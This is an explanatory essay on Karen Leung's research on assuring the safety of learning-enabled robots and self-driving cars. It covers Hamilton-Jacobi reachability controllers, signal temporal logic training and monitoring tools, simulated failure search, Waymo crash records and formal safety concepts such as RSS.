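# Karen Leung's Views on Assuring the Safety of Robots and Self-Driving Cars That Learn

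## Why Leung wants formal structure around learned components

Karen Leung is a robotics researcher at the University of Washington. She is an assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics and runs the Control and Trustworthy Robotics Lab. She also works part-time for NVIDIA's autonomous vehicle research group and has directed the UW-Amazon Science Hub since July 2025. She earned her doctorate at Stanford in 2021 under the roboticist Marco Pavone, with a thesis on making robots safe around people when some of the robots' components are learned from data.

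Engineers call a robot or car a learning-enabled system when they train some of its parts, such as perception, prediction or planning, on examples instead of writing every rule by hand. The trained parts belong to the autonomy stack, the software that turns sensor readings into predictions, plans and motor commands. A network that predicts what other drivers will do may be right on nearly every recorded drive, yet its makers may be unable to say on which drive it will be wrong, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows. Test scores measure how often it fails on the examples at hand, but they don't identify the conditions under which it fails.

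In her Stanford thesis, *On using formal methods for safe and robust robot autonomy*, Leung (2021) writes that as deep learning spreads through the autonomy stack, it becomes harder to determine a robot's performance and safety and to explain its behaviour. She treats these as prerequisites for using robots where mistakes can injure people. Such robots lack assurance, which is evidence or proof, under stated assumptions, that a system will behave acceptably. She looks for it in formal methods, mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and checking that it does. The thesis uses Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability, which works out the situations from which a robot can still escape a collision, and signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how measured quantities must behave over time.

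Leung keeps the learned components and describes formal methods as a "complement" to learning. The first half of her thesis pairs a learned model of human behaviour with a safety controller that intervenes only when the robot comes close to danger. In a seminar at the University of Washington in January 2023, she again presented HJ reachability as a complement to a planner that may itself be learned, for the moments when the robot meets something unexpected. With this division of labour, engineers can limit what the robot does without having to explain the planner, provided that a simpler component they do understand checks each command before it reaches the wheels.

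Engineers can also build formal structure into a learning method as an inductive bias, which limits or favours what the method can learn. In the 2023 seminar Leung asked what defines a safe or unsafe state, and proposed HJ reachability as an inductive bias for answering that from data. Leung (2024) made a similar proposal about control theory more broadly in *Towards trusted human-centric robot autonomy*. The idea leads to learned assumptions about how drivers behave, but the older use of reachability, as a check beneath the planner, has been tested more concretely in experiments.

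### How Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works

Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, applied the method to two cars that start side by side and must swap lanes on a short stretch of road, as cars do near a highway ramp. Their robot car already had a planner that used a predictive model of human drivers, but they gave three reasons not to rely on it alone. Planning with a probabilistic model makes a crash unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The model may also represent rare, dangerous behaviour poorly. Finally, the planner updated only about three times a second, which is too slow to respond to a driver who suddenly does something strange.

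The method starts with the state, a description of the situation. For the two cars, the state consisted of seven numbers: the other car's position relative to the robot (two numbers), its relative heading, its speed, and the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. From any state, one can compute the gap between the cars' outlines, which is positive when the cars are apart and negative when they overlap, meaning they have crashed.

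A positive gap now does not guarantee one a second later, so the calculation works backwards from crashes and treats the lead-up as a game. The robot chooses its steering and its driving or braking force to keep the smallest gap as large as possible, while the other driver chooses a turn rate and an acceleration to shrink it. The value function V gives the smallest gap that results from each starting state when both play perfectly. If V is above zero, the robot can avoid a collision whatever the other driver does. The states where V is zero or below form the avoid set, in which a sufficiently hostile driver can force a collision. Because V comes from a distance, a value of −0.3 means 30 centimetres of overlap under perfect play on both sides.

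The backward reachability calculation assumes a hostile driver, but it rules out fewer states than forward reachability does. Forward reachability forbids the robot to go anywhere the other car could be in the next few seconds, and the forbidden region soon fills the road. The backward calculation takes account of the robot's ability to react, so if the other car swerves, the robot can swerve too. Some of the states it rules out may surprise a driver. When the robot is the faster car, for instance, the space close behind the other car is unsafe because the driver ahead might brake hard.

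Solving the game takes far too long to do on the road. The team solved it in advance and stored V in a table that the car could consult almost instantly. The car's tracking controller, the software that turns a planned path into steering and force commands, normally ignored the table's restrictions. Only when V fell to a small buffer ε did it have to choose a command u_R that satisfied

min over u_H of ∇V(x) · f(x, u_R, u_H) ≥ 0

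Here x is the state, u_H is the other driver's action, f describes how the state changes, and ∇V is the slope of V. The expression on the left is the rate at which V changes under the driver's most harmful action, so the rule forbids any command that would let V fall. At this point, earlier systems switched to the most evasive manoeuvre. Leung and colleagues let the controller choose whichever permitted command best served the original plan, and called the result minimally interventional.

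### The lane-swapping experiment

The robot in the 2020 trials was X1, a full-scale research car from Stanford's Dynamic Design Lab that a computer can steer, drive and brake. Its controller issued a new command 100 times a second. In the main trials, the other car was virtual. A person drove it with a joystick, and X1's software received its exact state. In a further set, a person drove a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car with a mast on top, and X1 had to track that car with its own laser scanners. The team reduced the speeds from a highway average of about 28 metres per second to about 8, and to 4 with the small car.

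The drivers swerved blindly towards X1 on purpose, and the paper's claim covers drivers who mean to collide as well as careless ones. The team compared three controllers. The first only tracked the plan and did not react to the intrusion. The second switched to the most evasive manoeuvre when V ran low, which threw the car well outside its lane. The new controller swerved or braked about as much as it needed to. Across repeated trials, it nearly matched the switching controller on safety, measured by how far and for how long V stayed below zero, and plain tracking on efficiency, measured by the forces on the car. In a separate simulation, the team tried a simpler method that assumed the other car would hold its speed and heading. The other car curved into the robot's lane and the two collided, while the reachability controller avoided a collision.

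These results are good for a demonstration, but V dipped below zero in every case, on the track and in simulation, which should never happen under the theory. Leung and colleagues traced the failure mainly to the model of their own car. The table assumed that X1 could change its steering angle instantly, but turning the wheels from one limit to the other took about two seconds. In one trial V fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, faster than the steering could follow. A bigger buffer would not have solved the problem, because one large enough to give the steering time would have kept X1 from swapping lanes even with a considerate driver alongside.

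The model made the opposite error about the human's car, letting it change the curvature of its path instantly, which no real car can do. As a result, X1 sometimes swerved away from a car that was only slightly off-centre in its own lane. Some swerves also went beyond the lane boundaries, and the team had to add a separate constraint to keep X1 on the road.

### Conditions on the guarantee

A reachability guarantee is a theorem about a model, and the experiment shows how much it depends on the stated assumptions. The infinite-horizon version also assumed that the human's car was no more capable than the robot's. The software treated the safety rule as a soft constraint, with a heavy penalty for breaking it, so that the controller could always find an answer. The table covered only one other car. Leung and colleagues conceded that guaranteeing absolute safety on crowded roads may not be realistic.

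Perception is the larger gap. V depends on where the other car is, and in the main trials X1 had the other car's exact position. On a real road, a learned detector would supply it. If the detector misses the car, V stays high and the safety rule never activates. A check beneath the planner therefore protects against bad plans but not against perception errors. The Control & Trustworthy Robotics Lab describes its aim as safety assurances "throughout" the stack, which goes well beyond what the 2020 controller provided.

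Computing the tables can also take a long time. The table for the two cars had about ten million entries and took roughly 70 hours on an eight-core processor, even with a grid so coarse that neighbouring points lay 2.5 metres apart along the road. A separate table for the car and a wall needed only five numbers per state and took about 40 minutes. Each number added to the state multiplies the size of the table, and the obvious way to fix the steering error was to add one or two. With nine grid values for each, adding two would make the table 81 times as large and, at the same speed per entry, increase the computing time from 70 hours to nearly eight months.

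Researchers now get around much of this by training a neural network to approximate V. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026, Technical University of Berlin) trains networks offline on reachability solutions. At run time, they turn the robot's current observations into a safety function quickly enough for a controller to use. Derajić tested them on ground and aerial robots. One of his methods replaces the grid with a tree search over extreme control inputs and handles systems with up to 13 state variables.

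The drawback is that the safety check now contains a learned component, to which Leung's original question also applies. Derajić has a partial answer. In his avoidance problems, V can never exceed the present distance to an obstacle, so he computes that distance directly and has the network learn only a correction to subtract from it. However badly the network errs, it cannot label a spot inside a detected obstacle as safe. It can still be wrong about whether a fast-moving robot near the obstacle has time to stop. A control barrier function is a function of the state whose rate of change a controller constrains so that the system never leaves a safe set. Derajić calls his functions barrier "candidates" because nobody has yet proved that constraining them this way keeps the system in a safe set.

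### Safety by record

One can accept Leung's premise that nobody can say when a network will fail and still doubt that formal structure is the remedy. Another approach is to count how often the whole car fails on real roads and compare that with human drivers, as Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, does. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the September 2026 figures, which are 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a reduction of 82 percent, according to the company statement in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives a reduction of 95 percent for serious crashes.

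Percentages like these can rest on very different amounts of evidence. In June, after 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, regardless of fault. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gave the difference as 45 crashes. If 45 is 94 percent of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 48 and Waymo had about three. Because three is such a small count, ordinary counting statistics allow for a true reduction of anything from roughly 82 to 99 percent. Even 82 percent would be excellent, but the result provides little evidence about the rarest and worst events. The figure for all injury crashes, 707 fewer, is much more reliable.

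In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, published its own study of Waymo, covering about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The difference varied widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) lists reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception. Hughes (2026) was more sceptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, arguing that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

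Even after those discounts, the record is strong evidence that reachability cannot provide, because it covers the whole car, including detectors and tyres, among real people. A mistaken assumption about steering speed would soon show up in it. The record counts against the view that a car with learned parts cannot be shown to be safe without formal proof, but Leung's abstracts make only the weaker claim that learned parts make safety harder to show.

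A crash record, though, describes only the roads and software that produced it. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. A record also comes late, since a developer needs some other reason to think a car is safe before sending it out to collect the miles. Waymo reports that its driving system also goes through a safety review. Crash totals don't show which parts of the stack prevented crashes, so they are not evidence against formal structure as such. A record estimates how often harm occurs in conditions the cars have already met, while a reachability argument also covers situations that no car has met yet, as long as the model holds there.

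### StressDream and the search for failures

Leung has also contributed to testing in simulation, which falls between proof and road miles. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026), which she co-wrote with eight others, uses video world models to look for failures. A video world model is a neural network that takes recent camera images and a robot's intended actions and generates a video of what might happen next. Developers can try out actions in these videos without risking the robot. But the model usually generates an ordinary future, so developers can miss a possible failure. For example, when a robot arm in the video drops an open bag of coffee beans from a height, the beans stay in the bag, and the developer concludes that the action was fine.

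These world models are diffusion models, which turn random noise into video step by step. With the images and actions fixed, the starting noise alone determines which future appears. StressDream searches for noise that leads to a bad outcome. A second network, which can interpret both video and text, receives the generated clip and a question such as whether the beans have spilled. The score is the network's log-probability for "yes" minus its log-probability for "no", and StressDream adjusts the noise in the direction that raises this score. The aim is to find the action whose worst plausible outcome is least bad, as in the game between the two cars, with noise replacing the hostile driver.

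An unrestricted search would soon produce nonsense, such as cars melting into one another. Seo and colleagues therefore penalise noise that no longer resembles a typical random draw, either because its overall size is wrong or because it contains local patterns or favoured frequencies. They tested this penalty on a simulated car whose steering randomly reversed one time in five. Because they knew the true dynamics, they could check which action sequences could end in failure. StressDream found most of the dangerous sequences and rarely flagged a safe one, but it raised many false alarms without the penalty.

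The main results come from robot arms. Of 100 recorded failures in tasks such as stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans, human judges found 54 percent in unsteered videos and 94 percent in steered ones. The team then used the method to improve a policy, the network that chooses the robot's actions. They retrained it on 40 successful demonstrations per task, giving a tenth of the usual weight to any demonstration that steering could turn into a failure. The success rate rose from 39 to 71 percent, with 20 trials per task. For driving, the steered videos matched requested events, such as a pedestrian stepping out, better than randomly sampled videos did. The team did not retrain a driving policy.

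StressDream does not provide the kind of guarantee that reachability aims at. It makes small local adjustments to the noise, so a search that finds no failure does not show that none exists. The failures it finds are plausible only according to the world model. When the team asked a driving model that had never trained on collisions to produce one, the other car vanished from the scene. Someone must also think of the failure and describe it in words before the search can begin, and the score sometimes rises without a meaningful change in the video. The method flagged some demonstrations that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues suggest that many of these were risky and turned out well by luck, which is reasonable, but the rate of false alarms on real tasks remains unknown. Steering a driving clip of two and a half seconds takes about half an hour on a high-end processor. The team also scored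 fixed sequences of actions one at a time inside the world model, without letting a policy respond to what it saw, so the tests do not cover mistakes that build up as a robot reacts to the results of its earlier moves.

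## Temporal logic as a way to state and check robot behaviour

Under the heading "Structured Reasoning for Robot Learning", the Control & Trustworthy Robotics Lab repeats a worry from Leung's thesis that robots become harder to explain as they learn more from data. The lab wants to build structured reasoning into the learning to make the algorithms "more interpretable and robust". In her NVIDIA profile, Leung lists a similar interest in "structured and interpretable deep learning models grounded by logic". The logic she has used most is signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004.

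### How STL scores behaviour

An STL formula describes a signal, a series of measurements such as a car's speed every tenth of a second. The simplest formulas, called predicates, compare a measured quantity with a constant, as in "the gap is more than 2 metres". Engineers combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and add temporal operators to say when they must hold. "Always" requires a condition at every step of a time window, and "eventually" requires it at at least one step. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to a moment when another becomes true, as in "stay below walking pace until the pedestrian is 5 metres away".

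STL also gives each formula a number, its robustness, which is positive if the signal satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. For a predicate, robustness is the margin between the measurement and the constant. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the window, because the worst moment determines whether the robot kept the rule, and "eventually" takes the largest. Similarly, "and" takes the smallest margin among its conditions, "or" takes the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. "Until" finds the smallest margin involved for each moment at which the second condition might take over, then takes the largest of these.

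Suppose the rule is "always keep more than 2 metres away" and a robot records gaps of 3.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2 metres. Its robustness is

min(1.0, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2) = −0.2

so the robot broke the rule by 20 centimetres. If the third gap grew by 10 centimetres, the score would rise by 0.1, but an equal change in any other gap would leave it where it was. Only the third sample therefore has a gradient, the slope that a learning program follows to improve a score. The program would adjust one point at a time, and a single noisy reading could decide the result.

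Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2022), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, dealt with this by smoothing the minimum. One of their formulas replaces it with

−(1/β) log Σ exp(−β mᵢ)

where the mᵢ are the margins and β sets how closely the result follows the true minimum. With β = 5, the third sample receives about 84 percent of the gradient, the fourth 11 percent and the second 4 percent, and the score is −0.23. Too much smoothing can mislead. Their other formula is a weighted average of the margins, and with β = 1 it gives the same four gaps a score of +0.18, as if the robot had kept its distance. In practice, programmers can raise β as training goes on.

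### Training a network through a formula

The 2022 paper presents STLCG, a tool that connects such formulas to neural networks. Training software treats a network as a computation graph, a chain of simple operations, and works backwards through it to find how each adjustable number affects the final error. A robustness score is also a chain of simple operations, so STLCG writes it as the same kind of graph and attaches it to the network's output. For "always", STLCG reads the signal backwards from the end and keeps the smallest margin so far. This gives the rule's score from each moment onwards, which STLCG needs when one temporal operator is nested inside another.

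In one case study, Leung and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce a noisy curve. They assumed an engineer knew that the true curve stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 from time 1 to time 2.75, although the noisy data did not. An ordinary network fit the noise and left this band. The team then added a penalty to the training error, equal to twice the amount by which the output violated the formula for this rule, and the output stayed within the band more reliably. The penalty was zero whenever the output satisfied the formula, so it didn't push the output further inside the band.

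A second example used a rule to supply information that the data lacked. The network saw ten time steps of a signal and learned to predict the next ten. The rule was that the signal would later settle between 0.4 and 0.6, so the team ran the predictions past the end of the data and penalised those that failed to settle. The trained network correctly predicted both the next ten steps and the later settling. Leung and colleagues suggest that a traffic model could use the same method to learn that drivers keep to the right. Both examples use invented curves, so they are stronger evidence that the method works mechanically than that it helps on a road.

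Reading a signal one step at a time is slow. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), which Leung co-wrote, replaces the step-by-step pass with masking, a technique from the transformer networks behind modern language models. STLCG++ copies the signal into a table with one column for each starting moment, hides the entries outside the rule's time window, and takes the minimum or maximum of every column at once. On graphics processors, this cut computing time by about 85 percent in one programming library and 95 percent in another.

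The lab reports a speed-up of more than 1,000 times, a figure from a narrower test that scored one short rule over many time windows. On a laptop, STLCG++ scored 90,000 windows together in under two milliseconds, while STLCG took about five seconds to score 190 one after another. The tables also use a lot of memory, which grows with the square of the signal's length and, for "until", with the cube. STLCG++ took about nine times as long as STLCG on the "until" rule in one of the two libraries when run on an ordinary processor.

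Masking also lets a program use gradients to adjust the time window, which STLCG could not do. Kapoor and colleagues used this to find when a condition held in noisy signals. That would help an engineer who knows what should happen but not exactly when.

Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) criticised both toolboxes in *GradSTL* for assuming that samples come at even intervals. If a robot records ten times a second, five steps last half a second, but if its sensor drops readings, the same five steps may cover two seconds, which changes the meaning of "stay for five steps". GradSTL uses the actual time of each sample. The team used a theorem prover to prove that it scores formulas correctly, and generated the program from the proof. They tested it on a simulated medical robot that had 50 seconds to fetch medicine, give it to a patient and return to its dock, with more samples where the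 furniture was close. After 500 rounds of adjustment, the path satisfied the rule. Uneven sampling allows closer checks of risky stretches, but no version of STL for sampled signals can detect a violation that falls between two samples.

### Rules, penalties and guarantees

The same formula can serve as a rule for people to read, a penalty in training or a condition that a robot provably meets, and these uses are easy to confuse. Writing "keep 2 metres away" in STL does not change the robot. Adding it as a penalty changes what the network learns, but the network may still break the rule in situations unlike its training data, or when doing so lowers the rest of its error. Leung and colleagues state that the penalty does not guarantee that the network will follow the rule.

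In the STLCG++ paper, Kapoor and colleagues used STL scores to guide a diffusion model as it generated robot paths that were meant to visit two regions and stay in each for a set time. Only 52 percent of the paths satisfied one version of the rule, and 62.5 percent satisfied the other. The researchers regard this as a way to promote safer behaviour, but they give no success rate for the same model without guidance, so it is hard to say how much the guidance helped.

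Guaranteeing that a robot obeys a rule requires restricting its output, as the reachability controller did for the Stanford car. Chevallier and colleagues describe an existing method that alters a network's output so that it must satisfy an STL formula, but the method does not handle "until" and covers only tasks of reaching or avoiding circular regions. The proofs behind GradSTL concern how a path is scored, so they don't guarantee what the robot will do.

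### Whether people can read the formulas

Even a perfect guarantee that a robot follows a rule is only as good as the rule, so it matters whether people understand the rules they write. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of an older logic related to STL, points out that software will apply a formula as written even if the user has misunderstood it.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Given the starting positions and an STL rule for one team, they had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. They were right 45 percent of the time on average. Answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent, since half of the rules in the pool were valid. Participants did worst on rules that allowed the team to lose, which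 are the ones a safety check is meant to catch. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the formulas into indented English or decision trees made no significant difference.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. Participants in their game had to foresee every plan that a rule permits, which is harder than reading "keep 2 metres away", but someone who approves a safety rule for a robot has to do much the same.

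Specialists can also make mistakes in writing these formulas. To send a simulated robot to region A and then to region B, Leung and colleagues wrote "(eventually inside A) until (eventually always inside B)". Under their definition, "until" is satisfied at the first time step if both halves are true then, and "eventually inside A" is true then if the robot visits A at any later time. The formula therefore requires only that the robot visit A at some point and end up staying in B, so a path could cross B on its way to A and still pass. One of the two rules in the STLCG++ diffusion test has the same form but requires only a short stay in each region, so the robot can visit them in either order.

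In the STLCG paper, interpretability has a narrower meaning, which the experiment by Siu and colleagues did not test. One example trains a network to generate three families of curves, using an internal variable with three possible values. Normally nobody could say what each value stood for. An STL penalty ties the values to curves that settle at 0.7, 0.35 and 0, so an engineer can tell what each one means. The network with the penalty reproduced all three families and the one without it did not, although Leung and colleagues concede that longer training might have been enough to do so without the penalty. The approach requires somebody to know the three families beforehand.

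### Embedding Temporal Logic

STL needs measured quantities, which a robot that works from camera images may not have. To check "the gripper is holding the cup", engineers would have to build a detector for holding, and if the rule changed to cover dropping the cup, they would have to build another. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) proposed Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) as an alternative. Leung co-authored this paper and its 2026 successor.

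An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an image. Networks trained on large collections of pictures tend to give similar scenes similar embeddings. An engineer using ETL supplies a reference picture, such as one of a fire, and the predicate "near a fire" then means that the current image's embedding is within a set distance of the reference picture's embedding. "Always", "eventually" and "until" work as before, so a rescue robot's task could be to reach a scene that resembles a picture of a victim while avoiding scenes that resemble a picture of a fire.

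The first experiments used ETL for planning. In a simulated house, the robot tried out action sequences in a world model, chose the one with the best score, carried out its first action and planned again. When the team measured straight-line distance between embeddings, the robot could visit one room, either of two rooms, or two rooms in order, though the score for the last task was barely above zero. With cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the embeddings, it managed only the first task. The person writing the rule therefore has to choose how to compare embeddings, a technical choice that has no obvious connection with rooms but can determine which tasks the robot completes.

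*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) deals with monitoring, in which a program checks a robot's behaviour as it runs and raises an alarm when the robot breaks a rule. In the paper's worked example, the rule is that the object must always look "not grasped". Over four frames, the distance to the nearest reference image rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth distance exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so the robustness is about −0.02 and the alarm sounds at that frame, when the gripper has closed on the object.

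Everything depends on the threshold. One of the team's methods picks the value that best matches labelled examples. The other uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a set of past cases into a guarantee about the next one. For each calibration run, the team finds the frames where the concept is truly present and records the largest distance among them, which belongs to the frame that is hardest to recognise. They sort these distances and take the k-th smallest, where

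k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

for n runs and an accepted error rate α. With 40 runs and α = 0.1, k is 37. In at least 90 percent of new runs, the monitor will then recognise the concept in every frame where it is present.

The guarantee assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that they come from the same distribution and that their order does not matter. Runs in a new building or with a failing robot may not meet this assumption. The guarantee also limits only missed detections, not false ones. This is cautious when the concept is a danger to avoid, but not when it is a condition that must persist. In the grasping example, a threshold of 0.43 would have kept the alarm from going off.

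### How well the monitors worked

The team first tested ETL on 100 simulated drives, where they knew the car's true position. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real events that the monitor detects). A perfect score is 1. ETL scored 0.85 for reaching a goal and 0.80 for entering the zone around an obstacle. It was correct in more than 96 percent of frames, but the published rates imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5 percent of frames, so a monitor that never detected the goal would have been correct about 95 percent of the time. The conformal threshold raised recall for the goal from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.92 for the obstacle zone, where a miss would matter most.

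For simulated robot arms, Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two monitors that learn what successful runs look like and flag anything unusual. These are the F1 scores:

| Task | ETL, best-match threshold | ETL, conformal threshold | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
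| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

ETL leads by a little on average, and with the threshold that carries the guarantee it only draws level with logpZO.

The real-world test used DROID, a large collection of recordings of robot arms. On five tasks with several phases, ETL had a mean F1 score of 0.813, against 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. That baseline is a small model from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence of how larger current models would do. ETL put the phases in the right order in four of the five episodes, and Qwen2-VL-2B did so in two. ETL got the order wrong on a task labelled "Tap → spoon", where the embeddings of the phases were too similar, even though it judged 94 percent of the frames in that episode correctly.

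In a further test, ETL found the order "hold, then release" in all 15 episodes, but its precision for "release" was only 0.16, because an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after one. The figures imply that the monitor reported a release in almost every frame. Since every episode contained a grasp followed by a release, such a monitor would find the right order even if it could not tell when the release happened. The encoder for DROID came from a video model trained on DROID itself. The team found that it separated the phases better than a general-purpose encoder, so engineers may not be able to use just any pretrained network.

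Kapoor and colleagues concede that ETL's predicates are "not yet fully interpretable in human-understandable terms". The 2025 paper had already raised the question of what an embedding distance of 0.1 between two images means. In the STL example, −0.2 meant 20 centimetres too close, which anyone could check with a tape measure, but the −0.02 in the grasping example has no such meaning. An engineer can still read the outer part of an ETL rule, look at the reference pictures and see which frame set off the alarm. But because the engineer cannot tell which feature of the image the network responded to, the difficulty that led the lab to use logic remains in the predicates.

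STL on a camera-driven robot has a similar weakness, since a learned detector would have to supply the distance, and an engineer might not be able to explain the detector's mistakes either. But the detector's output is in metres, so someone can compare it with the real gap. STL therefore keeps more of what made logic attractive when a robot can measure the relevant quantity, while ETL is more useful for concepts such as "holding" that are hard to express as a measurement. Kapoor and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a world model could turn the embeddings behind an alarm back into pictures for people to inspect. Those pictures would also come from a learned model, so they could show what the network had represented but not prove that it had represented the scene correctly.

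## How cautious a robot should be around people

The right distance in a rule such as "always keep more than 2 metres away" depends on what the other person might do next, so engineers have to make assumptions about people before they can write the rule. They can assume the worst that physics allows, as Leung and her co-authors did for the lane-swapping car. They can agree on reasonable assumptions and fix them as a rule for every car. Or they can learn the assumptions from how people behave, which Leung favours. In her 2023 talk *Towards Responsibility-aware Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Leung described a key challenge as finding a "minimum set of assumptions" about how other road users can reasonably behave.

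### The price of a braking assumption

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes the rule-based approach. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, based it on the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others. The three, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned that duty into formulas. For a car following another at the same speed v, a simplified version of their safe gap is

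vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2a)

where ρ is the following car's reaction time, b is its own braking and a is the assumed limit on the leading car's braking. The full formula also lets the following car speed up during the reaction time.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot car follows another car, both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The robot car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. If the car ahead may brake at 8 m/s², it could stop in 25 metres, so the gap must be 25 metres. If the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in 40 metres, and a gap of 10 metres is enough. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could carry 2,400 cars an hour at the larger gap and 4,800 at the smaller. But if the robot car keeps a gap of 10 metres and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the robot car hits it while travelling about 30 km/h faster.

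With no limit on the leading car's braking, the gap grows to 50 metres, because the robot must treat the car ahead as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and that regulators should set the limits. They also prove that a car obeying their rule never hits another from behind, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than the limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the rule for motion along the lane using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. Both proofs assume a limit, so they don't help a regulator choose between 5 and 8.

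### Safety concepts as versions of one game

Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, offered a way to compare such proposals. They define a safety concept as two functions, one that scores how safe a situation is and one that gives the actions each party may take in it. They argue that the game behind Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability can express all the main safety concepts for self-driving cars. An engineer only has to change what each party is trying to do, which controls it may use, or what counts as an unsafe outcome.

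| Safety concept | Assumption about the cars | Version of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The robot avoids a crash while the other car seeks one | Both may use any physically possible control |
| Forward reachable sets | Either car may go anywhere it physically can | Both cars seek a crash |
| NVIDIA's Safety Force Field | Each car follows some procedure for stopping | Both seek a crash, using only stopping procedures |
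| RSS | Each car brakes at a fixed rate | Each car has one possible control, so no choices remain |
| Contingency safety | Other cars carry on as assumed | The robot must also reach a standstill |
| Constant motion | Each car keeps its speed and steering | The controls never change |

The translation shows that supporters of worst-case analysis and of RSS disagree mainly about which controls to assume the other driver might use, not about the mathematics. The paper's version of RSS covers safe distances but not the rules about right of way or poor visibility. It also leaves out reaction time, which accounts for the whole 10-metre gap in the illustration, though Leung and colleagues note that controls that change over time could represent reaction time.

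The 2021 team also states that reachability cannot determine which concept is best, and in January 2023 Leung still described agreement on an "appropriate" one as elusive. The common framework can, however, incorporate data. In one example, the team reduced each car's steering limit as its speed rose, down to a fifth of the full range at top speed, and the unsafe region changed noticeably. The team chose those limits by hand and proposed learning them from driving data instead.

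### Learning the limits from drivers

Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, did this with control barrier functions (CBFs). A CBF b is zero or positive when the state x is safe and negative when it is not. In every state, at least one control u must satisfy

rate of change of b(x) under u ≥ −α(b(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A car that obeys this condition may approach danger, but it must do so more slowly as it gets closer, and at b = 0 it can go no further. Suppose b is the distance to a wall in metres and α(b) = 0.5b. The car may then close in at 5 m/s from 10 metres away, but at only 1 m/s from 2 metres away. A steeper α allows bolder driving. Because steering and acceleration do not change a car's position instantly, the team used a higher-order version that applies the same kind of limit twice,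 with two α functions.

The team learned these functions from recordings of safe driving. They assumed that reasonable drivers never put themselves where a crash is unavoidable, and searched for α functions that would permit nearly every recorded control but little else. Without the second requirement, a very steep α would permit everything. The method needs no recordings of crashes. The team first tested it on simulated driving around a round obstacle. They had generated this driving from known α functions, and three of the four mathematical forms they tried came close to reproducing it.

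For two cars on a highway, Leung and colleagues learned a condition from data on drivers swapping lanes and added it to the reachability game. The other driver still chooses the most harmful control, but only from those that leave the robot some way to satisfy the condition. In the usual game, the second player has the advantage of seeing the first player's move. When the players share a condition, the advantage shifts to the first player, because the second has to satisfy the condition whatever the first has done. Leung and colleagues let the other car move first, which makes the result more cautious and avoids relying on the other driver to satisfy the condition.

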